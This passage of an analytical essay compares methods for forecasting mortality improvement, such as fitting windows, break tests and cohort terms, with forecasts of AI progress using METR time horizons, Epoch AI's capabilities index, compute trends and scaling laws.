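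By contrast, some forecasters who expected very fast progress overestimated its pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped to publish in April 2025. By February 2026, measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July put it at about 75%. The table combines examples from both reviews.

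| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
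| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion in September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% in mid-2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Forecasting survey: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% at end of 2025 |

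The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though full validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original work.

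The six low forecasts in the table should not count as separate pieces of evidence, because better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of new models in 2025 would have been too low on all of these. But most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

Todd gives uncertainty about the trend as one reason the forecasts were too low. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the newer one, and the newer one continued. Official statisticians had made a similar compromise when they combined recent death rates with a twentieth-century average.

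Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve like the one used for the combined capability scales, the progress that takes a score from 1% to 5% would later take it from 20% to about 57%. A forecaster who extends the early gain of four points would expect only 24%. The curve flattens again near the top. This may help explain why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, since its best score was already 72% when *AI 2027* appeared. Mortality forecasters are less likely to make this error because they work with percentage changes in a rate that is still far from zero at the ages when most people die.

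### A forecast overtaken in a month

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 went out of date even faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives the reasoning behind it. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster.

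In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Going from 5 hours to the forecast 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 had apparently completed 1.3 of them, which left only one for the remaining ten months of the year. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, considered such slow growth implausible and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

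The February measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real jump could have been much smaller than it appeared. The test contained 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which made chance a less likely explanation for the jump.

In November 2026, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. If that figure is comparable, the January forecast was too low and the February guess looks too high, because the horizon would have to more than double in the last weeks of the year to reach it. The comparison is loose because METR had added longer tasks by November, while Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the earlier set. Cotra doubted that METR could extend that set far enough to measure such long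 horizons.

### Whether to correct for the last error

The mortality record supports the idea that forecast errors run in one direction for long periods, but it contains fewer independent errors than projections. Projections made in 1981, 1983 and 1985 would all have missed the same acceleration in the 1990s, so fifty years of British projections amount to about two runs of errors, one low and one high. The pattern was clearer for men. Improvement among women in England and Wales moved between 1.1% and 1.6% a year from the 1950s to 2004, without rising steadily.

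If errors persist, adjusting each forecast by the last error might make it more accurate. Gallop's figures for men allow a rough test of this. A simple forecast is that improvement in each period will equal improvement in the period before. A corrected forecast raises that figure by the amount the last simple forecast was too low, or lowers it by the amount it was too high.

| Period | Simple forecast | Corrected forecast | Actual improvement a year |
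|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–81 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 1981–91 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1991–2004 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 2010s, before the pandemic | 2.3% | 2.8% | About 0.5% |

The last outcome is the CMI's figure for both sexes, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The correction reduces the error in the middle two periods to 0.1 points, from 0.5 or 0.6 with the simple forecast. It makes the forecast worse in the first and last periods, when the trend changed direction. Over all four periods, both methods have an average error of about 0.9 points. The corrected forecast has the largest single error, 2.3 points, and a pension fund may care more about one large error than about several small ones.

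AI forecasters have so far been in a similar position to mortality forecasters in the middle two periods. Todd reports fixing both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. The gain came while the fast trend continued, so it cannot show how the same adjustment would perform when the trend slows.

The mortality evidence supports forecasting from the current pace once there is good evidence for that pace, since the old average was a poor guide for decades. Past forecasts being too low is not enough reason to raise the new forecast further. Applying this to AI is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same, because a forecast above the current pace assumes that progress will keep accelerating. A forecaster who assumes this needs a reason, such as AI contributing more to AI research over time.

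A forecast may be wrong even when there is a good reason for it. Jarner had a reason in frailty theory, and wrote in October 2014 that there were "no signs of improvements decelerating" in most industrialised countries, but mortality improvements in England and Wales had begun to slow about three years earlier.

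## Choosing the fitting period and testing for a change of trend

Forecasters who extrapolate the current pace of mortality improvement must decide how many years to measure it over. One year is too few, because a harsh winter can make death rates rise even when the trend is downward. Forecasters therefore average over several years, called the fitting period or window. If the pace changed during the window, the average mixes the old pace with the new one. A shorter window can leave out the old pace, but a few unusual years can then distort the estimate.

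### What the window does to the forecast

Li, De Waegenaere and Melenberg (2014), in *The Choice of Sample Size for Mortality Forecasting*, cite an example from Hungary. A Lee-Carter model forecast rising death rates for men aged 45 to 55 when fitted to data from 1949 to 2003, but falling rates when fitted to data from 1989 to 2003.

The effect was smaller in the United States and the Netherlands, but still large enough to matter to a pension fund. When Li and colleagues shortened the window from 40 years to 10, their estimate of remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose by 7.2% for American men and 4.7% for American women, and by 6.7% for Dutch men and 2.7% for Dutch women. For American men, the increase is more than a year of life, which would add roughly 4% to a pension plan's liabilities based on Oppers and colleagues' estimate of 3% per additional year.

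A shorter fitting window makes the estimated drift of a random walk less precise. The estimate is an average of yearly steps, so its standard error is s/√n, where s is the size of a typical yearly shock and n is the number of steps. In the original American forecast, the drift was −0.365 and s was 0.652, which gives a standard error of 0.10 with forty steps and 0.21 with ten. With ten steps, the 95% interval for the drift runs from −0.77 to 0.04, so it doesn't rule out a drift of zero, meaning no improvement.

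Now suppose the drift changed ten years ago. Three-quarters of a 40-year window comes from before the change, so an estimate from that window misses three-quarters of the change. We can compare the two windows by adding the squared bias and squared sampling error for each. On average, the ten-year window is more accurate only if the drift changed by more than about 0.24, or two-thirds of its old value. For smaller changes, the 40-year window is more accurate.

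### Picking a starting year

Lee and Carter thought the length of the fitting period made little difference as long as it was over 20 years. In 2001, Lee and Miller started the period in 1950 and got a better fit. In 2002, Booth and colleagues replaced such judgements with a test, which Li and colleagues describe. For each possible starting year, the forecaster measures the model's error with the estimated index k, and again with a straight line in place of k. The ratio of the second error to the first is at least 1, and a ratio close to 1 means k was nearly straight. The forecaster then chooses the longest period with a ratio near 1. In Australian data, this gave a clear starting year of about 1968.

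The test gave Li and colleagues a clear starting year for American men (1965) but not for American women or for either sex in the Netherlands. The Dutch ratio kept rising as the window grew longer, probably because improvement had been speeding up throughout. A steadily bending curve has no straight section, so the test selects the shortest window available, which is also the noisiest. For American men, the best starting year also varied with age. It was in the mid-1970s for ages 41 to 60 and in the 1960s for ages 61 to 90, and there was no clear one for ages 21 to 40.

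Li and colleagues fit the model to windows of many lengths, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and give more weight to the lengths that would have predicted later death rates well. In a backtest on Dutch data for 2000 to 2009, this usually forecast better than a single window chosen by how well the model fitted it.

However, the method reacts slowly. In one simulation, the slope quadrupled ten years before the end of the data. The change was about 2.4 times the size of a typical yearly shock, so anyone comparing the yearly steps before and after the change should have noticed it within a few years. The method still gave most of the weight to windows of 40 to 50 years.

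### How a break test works

A break test searches directly for the date when the trend changed. *The impact of multiple structural changes on mortality predictions* (van Berkum, Antonio and Vellekoop, 2014) describes a procedure that works on any yearly index.

They first difference the index, replacing each value with its change from the year before. In a random walk with drift, these changes scatter around the drift. A bend in the index therefore becomes a step in the average change, which is easier to find. Suppose annual mortality improvement over ten years was 2.5%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 1%, 0%, 1%, 0% and 0.5%. The first five values average 2.1% and the last five average 0.5%.

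Next they search for the break dates with a method from the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared deviations from each period's average. Van Berkum and colleagues require each period to last at least five years, so that a couple of odd years cannot be mistaken for a new trend. In the example, the sum is 8.6 with a single average and 2.2 with a break in the middle.

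Extra breaks can only reduce the sum of squares, so the forecaster needs a way to decide when to stop. Van Berkum and colleagues compare every number of breaks from zero to five using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra number that a model has to estimate. In the form where lower is better, it is

BIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + p × ln(n),

where n is the number of observations, SSR is the sum of squares and p is the number of estimated quantities. The model without a break has two (an average and a variance), and its BIC is 3.1. The model with a break also has a second average and a date, and its BIC is −5.9, so the break is worth including.

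Finally, they project the index from its latest value using only the drift of the last period, but they estimate the size of the yearly shocks from the whole window, because the last period is often too short to show how volatile mortality can be.

Data on Dutch men aged 60 to 89 show why the number of breaks allowed matters. From 1960 to 2008, their mortality index appears to bend around 1972 and again around 2000. When van Berkum and colleagues allowed only one break, the estimated break was in 1993, when the trend changed little. When they allowed several, the estimated breaks were in 1972 and 2002, and the forecasts hardly depended on whether the data started in 1960, 1970 or 1980. This is because the forecasts then depended almost entirely on the period after 2002, which contains only six yearly changes.

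Breaks like these are common. Van Berkum and colleagues cite a study by Coelho and Nunes that allowed for one break and found one in 21 of 36 national series for men and women. In *Does the Impact of the Tobacco Epidemic Explain Structural Changes*, Peters, Mackenbach and Nusselder (2016) describe changes of trend since 1950 in most developed countries and test whether smoking explains them. Van Berkum and colleagues consider smoking an important reason why mortality in the Netherlands rose until 1970 and fell afterwards. A forecaster who knows of such a cause can accept a break based on fewer years of data.

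Finding breaks did not reliably improve the forecasts. Van Berkum and colleagues fitted many models to Dutch and Belgian data from 1950 to 2000 and forecast deaths from 2001 to 2008. Allowing for breaks made some models much more accurate and others less accurate. For one model of Dutch women, allowing one break increased the error, but allowing several reduced it. In the published version, van Berkum and colleagues (2016) report more robust projections but only a limited effect on how the models ranked. The backtest was also hard because, if Dutch men's mortality changed course in 2002, no test on data up to 2000 could have found the change.

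### When the slowdown in England and Wales became visible

Mortality improvement, measured by the CMI's five-year averages, fell from more than 2% a year to about 0.5% in the slowdown after 2011. The first of the low averages covers 2010 to 2015, so nobody could calculate it until 2015 had ended. The five low averages, for periods ending in 2015 to 2019, overlap. Together they contain nine yearly changes, fewer than two full five-year periods, so they are not five separate confirmations of the slowdown.

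A forecaster might have had to wait about seven years to detect the slowdown. This rough estimate assumes that the old rate was exactly 2%, the new one was 0.5%, and yearly improvements have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (I have no source for the 2 points, but the CMI describes single years as very volatile.) If the yearly shocks are permanent, as in a random walk, the average of n years has a standard error of 2/√n, so the gap of 1.5 points reaches two standard errors when n is about 7.

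If the shocks are temporary, the slowdown can be detected sooner. A bad flu season lowers one year's improvement and raises the next, and the two effects cancel out. A line fitted to the death rates themselves would then show the slowdown with about four years of data.

Both figures assume that the forecaster already suspected a break in 2011. Someone who searches all possible dates is more likely to find a break by chance and so needs stronger evidence, closer to three standard errors than two.

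| Type of yearly shock | Suspected date | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 7 years | 16 years |
| Temporary | 4 years | 5 years |

Mortality has shocks of both types. A forecaster who suspected a change in 2011 could probably have distinguished the slowdown from noise sometime between 2015 and 2018, and one without a date in mind would have needed longer. Jarner, who saw no deceleration in 2014, was writing too early to detect it under any of these assumptions.

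The CMI changed its methods at about the time this calculation suggests. In CMI_2016 it revised how it estimates current improvement, and in CMI_2018 it reduced smoothing over time. The pandemic disrupted the data before the slower pace had lasted ten years. Separating lasting changes from temporary ones remains an unsolved problem, and *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (Barigou and Robben, 2026) still lists this difficulty as a limitation of mortality models.

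### The faster trend in time horizons

AI forecasters face the same choice of window with far fewer observations. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives doubling times for several windows, on both the original and enlarged task sets.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
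|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 104-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | About 300-fold |

METR rounds the first figure to seven months, which would give about 11-fold growth over two years. The second, 131 days, is about 4.3 months. Switching from the first to the second therefore more than quadruples the time horizon forecast for two years ahead.

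Less than half of that move comes from the choice of window. On the original tasks, starting the fit in 2023 instead of 2019 raises the pace from 3.7 doublings in two years to 4.4. Switching to the enlarged set of tasks then raises it to 5.6. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

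Every row is based on a small number of models. METR remeasured 14 models on the enlarged tasks, 11 of which were the best available when released. The 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 23-fold and 113-fold growth over two years. METR chose 2023 because its new measurements begin then, not because of a break test.

The faster pace has continued since. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, estimates a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, based on 26 models up to April 2026. METR's November 2026 estimate is slightly faster, at about 3.6 months. A forecaster who waited for a long record at the new pace would have made forecasts that were too low throughout, as the official statisticians did in the 1980s.

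### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tested its capabilities index for a break in trend. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but the test used only the 17 that had set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. A similar test on METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

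Two lines had a lower (better) BIC than one, 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines did better in about 80% of them. The date of the change in slope was much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The new slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the old one.

Epoch AI fitted its lines to the index itself, whereas van Berkum and colleagues first take differences. The choice matters if AI progress behaves like a random walk, because a few lucky releases would then permanently shift the index, and two lines could fit it better than one even if the drift never changed.

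As a check, the mortality method can be applied to Epoch AI's published scores. From the start of 2022, the record score rose by 9.6, 0, 7.2, 0, 6.5, 10.0, 6.5 and 5.2 points in successive half-years. The first four gains average 4.2 points and the last four average 7.0. The difference is only about one standard error, and a model with a single average has a better BIC.

Eight observations are too few to rule out an acceleration, so this result does not refute Epoch AI's. It does show that the evidence for a break depends on treating departures from the line as temporary. The older slope also has little support, because only six of the 17 record-setting models came before the break, and the record hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

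Later data are a better test because they played no part in choosing the break. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the record rose by 9.4 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The faster slope implied a gain of 8.6 points over that period, and the slower one 4.6. But no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, when the faster slope implied a gain of about 12 points and the slower one about 6.5, so the actual gain was then roughly halfway between them. The result therefore depends on whether the comparison ends at a new record or during a gap between records.

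A break is also hard to tell from a curve that bends gradually. Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight shapes by fitting each to the early data, scoring its predictions for the next six months, then adding one observation and repeating. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on most measures, but several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures. Those curves imply much higher values a few years ahead. METR defends its choice of steady exponential growth over a faster-than-exponential curve with a comparison that ended in March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

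### Changes in the growth of compute

Training compute has a longer record, and two well-known estimates of its growth held for only a few years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The largest run in its data, for the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, used a little over 10^23 FLOP. Extending the trend to July 2025 gives more than 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10^26. The extrapolation is too high by a factor of tens of thousands because the burst of spending behind the trend was short.

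In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also found a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. In 2024, with more data, Sevilla and Roldán put growth at the frontier at four- to fivefold a year. A forecaster who had extended only the trend of the newest group would have made the opposite error and predicted much too little growth.

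The latest change is in hardware, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over two years, it would grow about 36-fold at the 2023 rate but only about sixfold at the newer rate.

Computing capacity is the sum of all the chips sold so far. When sales growth slows, capacity at first keeps growing faster than sales, and then the two rates converge. The rates appear to have converged already, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put growth in capacity at 2.6-fold over a year.

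If this pace lasts, training runs can grow fourfold a year only if developers give each one a larger share of their chips or train for longer, and they can't do either indefinitely. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take five years, compared with 3.3 years at fourfold growth. The chip data cover the whole market rather than a single developer, so they give reason to doubt the older compute trend but don't prove that it has ended.

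### Breaks in loss as models grow

Breaks in a scaling law occur at a certain size of model or amount of compute, not at a date. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for them in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, it is

L = E + A × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f).

Here x is the scale, such as compute, and E is the floor, as before. Well below the break point d, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to x^(−c). Well above it, the exponent becomes −(c + g). The value of f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three parameters. Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results from many kinds of task, including vision and language, and found that it usually predicted the results of larger models better than the alternatives did.

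A forecaster has to subtract the loss floor, E, before testing for breaks, because a test on the raw losses could mistake the usual flattening near E for a break. Death rates have no known floor over the range forecasters usually consider.

Developers can find some breaks cheaply by training models on both sides of them, but only up to the size of the largest model trained so far. Caballero and colleagues note that a sharp break beyond that size may not be detectable from the results of smaller models. Later studies found that test scores are harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

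### Forecasting when more breaks may come

Extending only the last trend assumes that no more breaks will occur, although the forecaster has found at least one in the data. Some mortality models therefore allow breaks to recur.

Van Berkum and colleagues describe a model by Sweeting, who fitted a chain of connected straight lines to mortality at ages 60 to 89 in England and Wales from 1841 to 2005. Sweeting estimated how often the slope had changed and by how much, then used both estimates to simulate future paths, which bend at different times. However, he tested each break as if its date had been known in advance. This makes breaks too easy to find, so the model may simulate too many of them.

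Future changes of trend add little to the forecast error at first but a great deal later. Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and once every 20 years, on average, the rate of improvement changes by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each shock adds to the error once, while a change in the rate of improvement adds to it every year afterwards. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, in percentage points of the log death rate.

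| Years ahead | Yearly shocks alone | Future breaks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 33.3 |

Another approach is a regime-switching model, in which the series moves back and forth between a few states. Milidonis and colleagues fitted one to American data from 1901 to 2005, with two states that differed mainly in how volatile mortality was, and it outperformed a random walk with constant drift. Van Berkum and colleagues reject such models for their own forecasts because using them means assuming that past conditions will return, and the Dutch rise and fall in smoking may never happen again. The approach seems better suited to temporary events. For example, a recent model cited by So and colleagues switches between normal mortality and the effects of heatwaves and epidemics.

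In *A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework*, Fung, Peters and Shevchenko (2016) let the size of the shocks change over time. This greatly improved the fit to long-run data for Danish men, which span wars and epidemics. But although such a model can identify volatile periods, it cannot predict whether the trend will be faster or slower when they end.

AI forecasters could copy Sweeting's simulations, which drew on 164 years of data, but they have too few breaks to estimate how often the slope changes. The time-horizon series shows perhaps one acceleration and no clear slowdown. Forecasters therefore have to use their judgement to estimate the chance of another break in AI progress, perhaps informed by chip supply or spending plans.

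A single break in the trend can matter within two years. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months for one year and then returned to doubling every seven months, they would grow 23-fold over the two years, about half the 48-fold growth forecast from the 4.3-month trend. A further acceleration would make that forecast too low by a similar factor.

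## Separating cohort effects from changes over time

A break test assumes that the trend changed for everybody at the same date. But some changes affect only people born around the same time, and persist as those people age. A forecaster who mistakes one kind of change for the other will expect improvement at the wrong ages. AI forecasters face a similar problem, because a steeper trend may come from a new type of model or from one laboratory overtaking another, rather than from faster progress everywhere.

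### The generation born around 1931

People born in the UK between 1925 and 1945 have had faster mortality improvement than the generations just before and after them, with the pattern centred on those born around 1931. The actuary Richard Willets drew attention to this pattern in 1999 and looked for its causes in *The cohort effect: insights and explanations* (2004), using data on deaths by cause and research from other fields. A cohort effect would explain why the fastest improvement in Gallop's figures moved to older ages from one decade to the next, as people born around 1930 aged.

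Actuaries and demographers have proposed several causes. This generation smoked less than the one before it, ate a rationed but adequate diet during the war, and was still young when the National Health Service opened in 1948. Each would affect people for life, so forecasters had reason to expect the advantage to continue.

In 2002 the CMI found the same pattern among male pensioners and men with life insurance, though the peak was among those born in 1926. Its existing projections did not allow for this, so it issued three interim versions. The extra improvement died away by 2010 in the "short cohort" version, by 2020 in the "medium cohort" and by 2040 in the "long cohort". Someone born in 1931 would be 109 in 2040, so the "long cohort" version in effect assumed that the advantage would last for life.

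The choice of version mattered a lot. Suppose the favoured generation was improving by 2 percentage points a year more than its neighbours in 2002, and this extra improvement shrank in a straight line to zero. By the end date, its death rates would be about 8% lower than without the extra improvement in the short version, 16% lower in the medium and 32% lower in the long. Actuaries could see the effect clearly in past data but still have little idea which version to use.

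### A term for year of birth

The Lee-Carter model has no place for such a generation. Its single index moves all ages in fixed proportions, so its errors for people born in 1931 form a diagonal line through the table of death rates, at age 50 in 1981, 60 in 1991 and 70 in 2001. In 2006 Arthur Renshaw and Steven Haberman added a term to absorb them:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + w(x) × g(t − x) + e(x,t).

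The first two terms are from the Lee-Carter model. Since t is the calendar year and x is age, t − x is the year of birth. The function g has one value for each birth year, so a 70-year-old in 2001 and a 71-year-old in 2002 share the value g(1931). The weight w(x) lets the effect of birth year vary with age.

This is attractive for a pension fund because most of its future pensioners are already adults. The forecaster can estimate their values of g from their death rates so far and carry those values forward. Only the period index k still needs a forecast for them. But this advantage depends on being able to separate g from k.

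### Why the split has no unique answer

Take the simplest version of the model, in which b(x) and w(x) both equal 1, and write c for the year of birth:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + k(t) + g(c), where c = t − x.

Now choose any number δ. Add δx to the age effect a(x), subtract δt from the period effect k(t), and add δc to the cohort effect g(c). The total changes by

δx − δt + δc = δ(x − t + c),

which is zero, because c = t − x. Every fitted death rate is exactly as it was. There are infinitely many sets of effects that fit equally well, one for each value of δ, and more data cannot help to choose among them.

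For example, suppose death rates fall by 2% a year at every age. This could reflect conditions improving by 2% each calendar year, with no differences between generations. Equivalently, setting δ = −0.02 removes the period effect. Each generation then has death rates 2% lower than the generation born a year earlier, and the age effect rises less steeply to compensate. Both descriptions give the same past death rates, but they can lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who uses the generational description, and thinks that people born after 2000 will be no healthier than those born in 2000, expects improvement to stop at age 40 in 2040 and at age 65 in 2065. A forecaster who extends the period trend expects improvement to continue at both ages.

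Actuaries can still detect from the data that one generation improved faster than its neighbours, provided the three effects really are additive. Changing δ adds the same amount to every step from one birth year to the next, so the differences between steps stay the same. If death rates fell by 3% between the 1930 and 1931 cohorts and by 1% between the 1910 and 1911 cohorts, another value of δ could turn these into 2% and 0%, but the gap would still be two percentage points. Actuaries cannot measure how much of the steady, long-run fall is due to cohort effects. Modellers usually require g to have no overall slope, a convention that assigns the steady fall to the calendar year.

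Renshaw and Haberman's full model has varying weights, so this exact swap is generally impossible. But a near-swap often fits almost as well, and small changes in the data can then produce very different estimates. In 2009, Andrew Cairns and colleagues compared eight mortality models and found that Renshaw and Haberman's fit the data for American men best. They also found that its estimates changed with the range of data, and they questioned whether it was suitable for forecasting.

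### False cohorts and real ones

Some cohort effects come from counting errors. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of people at risk, which statisticians commonly estimate from the mid-year population. This works well when births are spread evenly, but British births in 1919 rose sharply after soldiers came home from the First World War.

Suppose, to simplify, that births jumped by half in the middle of 1919. In the middle of 2000, everyone aged 80 was born after the jump. But some of the people who spent part of that year aged 80 were born before the jump, so the mid-year count overstates the average number at risk by about 4%, and the death rate comes out about 4% too low. At age 81 the error goes the other way, and the rate is about 6% too high. A year later the same two errors appear at ages 81 and 82. The errors follow the same people for the rest of their lives,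 as a real cohort effect would.

In *Phantoms Never Die* (2016), Cairns, Blake, Dowd and colleagues found that uneven births had caused errors of more than 9% in the estimated size of some cohorts in England and Wales. Such errors can grow as a cohort ages, because statisticians update a population between censuses by subtracting recorded deaths, and no deaths are recorded for people who never existed. If an estimate of 1,100 includes 100 of these phantoms, the error is 10% of the real population, and it rises to 20% after 500 deaths.

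Uneven births in 1919 can explain a sharp ridge at one or two birth years but are a poor explanation for a pattern that covers twenty years of births. The doubts about the 1931 generation are more general. Murphy's *The ‘golden generations’ in historical context* (2009) discusses the limits of national cohort data at a time when official and actuarial projections in Britain treated this generation as the key to future mortality. Murphy's *Reexamining the dominance of birth cohort effects on mortality* (2010) covers the two best-known modern examples, people born around 1930 in Britain and in Japan. It examines the graphs that researchers used to identify cohort patterns and finds the case for dominant cohort effects less robust than many assumed.

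Another objection is that few health care interventions target people by birth year. Dan Ryan of the insurer Just raised it at an actuarial meeting in May 2026, recorded in *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages* (Daneel, Bale and colleagues, 2026). Screening programmes invite particular age groups from a particular date, and British treatment guidelines refer to a patient's current age or ethnic group. The only intervention Ryan could name that targets a cohort is the ban on selling tobacco to people born from 2009 onwards. If most causes of improvement depend on age and date, a birth-year term may describe them badly.

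A policy based on age can create a cohort effect, which weakens the objection. England invites men for a single scan for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery, in the year they turn 65. Men who passed 65 before the programme reached their area received no invitation, so the benefit goes to men born from about the mid-1940s onwards and stays with them as they age. Ryan's own list of possible reasons for fast improvement among people born between 1952 and 1961 includes both lifelong influences, such as childhood nutrition and lower exposure to obesity, and treatments that arrived on particular dates, such as statins and stents.

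Daneel and colleagues explain that CMI_2024, a recent version of the CMI's model, introduced several period terms so that different ages can follow different trends in the same years. This suits the years since the pandemic, when deaths from dementia have been lower than expected above age 80, while heart disease and cirrhosis have kept mortality high between 45 and 65. A model with one period index and a birth-year term could have attributed some of that contrast to when people were born. It would then have projected high mortality in old age for people now in their fifties, whether or not the causes lasted.

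### Reasoning models as a generation

The closest AI equivalent of a birth cohort is a generation of models that share a training approach. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, are the obvious candidate. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether they explain the recent acceleration, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks.

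Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Two of them correspond roughly to the actuary's choice between period and cohort effects. A line with a break is like a period effect, since it changes the pace for every model released after some date. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and all other models is closer to a cohort effect, because the older type can continue at its own pace while the newer type does better.

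The separate lines did best overall on the first three measures, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. This result held when Epoch AI changed which releases it counted and how it handled the gaps between them. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in training.

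This is some evidence for a generation effect, but the comparison favours the separate lines because they can include a sudden jump, while the two parts of the broken line have to meet. If the data contain a jump, the separate lines will predict better even if every kind of model sped up afterwards.

The two generations also overlapped only briefly. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, which leaves less than six months in which both kinds set records. Outside those months, a model's generation can't be separated from whether it came out early or late.

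The scores of non-reasoning models suggest that something else changed as well. Epoch AI estimates that these models improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models, but the 6 averages two very different years. The best non-reasoning score hardly moved until February 2024, then rose by 11.1 points over the following year. Measurement error could account for perhaps 4 of those points. Even so, non-reasoning models seem to have sped up at about the same time, which looks more like a period effect. Alternatively, the labels may be too crude. Epoch AI acknowledges that longer computation when answering, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and written-out reasoning all spread over the same few months, though not in exactly the same models.

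### A record is a maximum

Most AI trends follow the frontier, the best score achieved by any model so far, so they depend on which laboratory is in front. Suppose two laboratories improve at constant rates, with scores of 100 + 8t and 94 + 11t after t years.

| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 105 | 108 |
| 2 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
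| 3 | 124 | 127 | 127 |
| 4 | 132 | 138 | 138 |

The lines cross at t = 2, where both scores are 116. The frontier rises by 8 points a year before that and by 11 afterwards. A break test would correctly find this change in slope, but a forecaster would be wrong to conclude that anyone had sped up.

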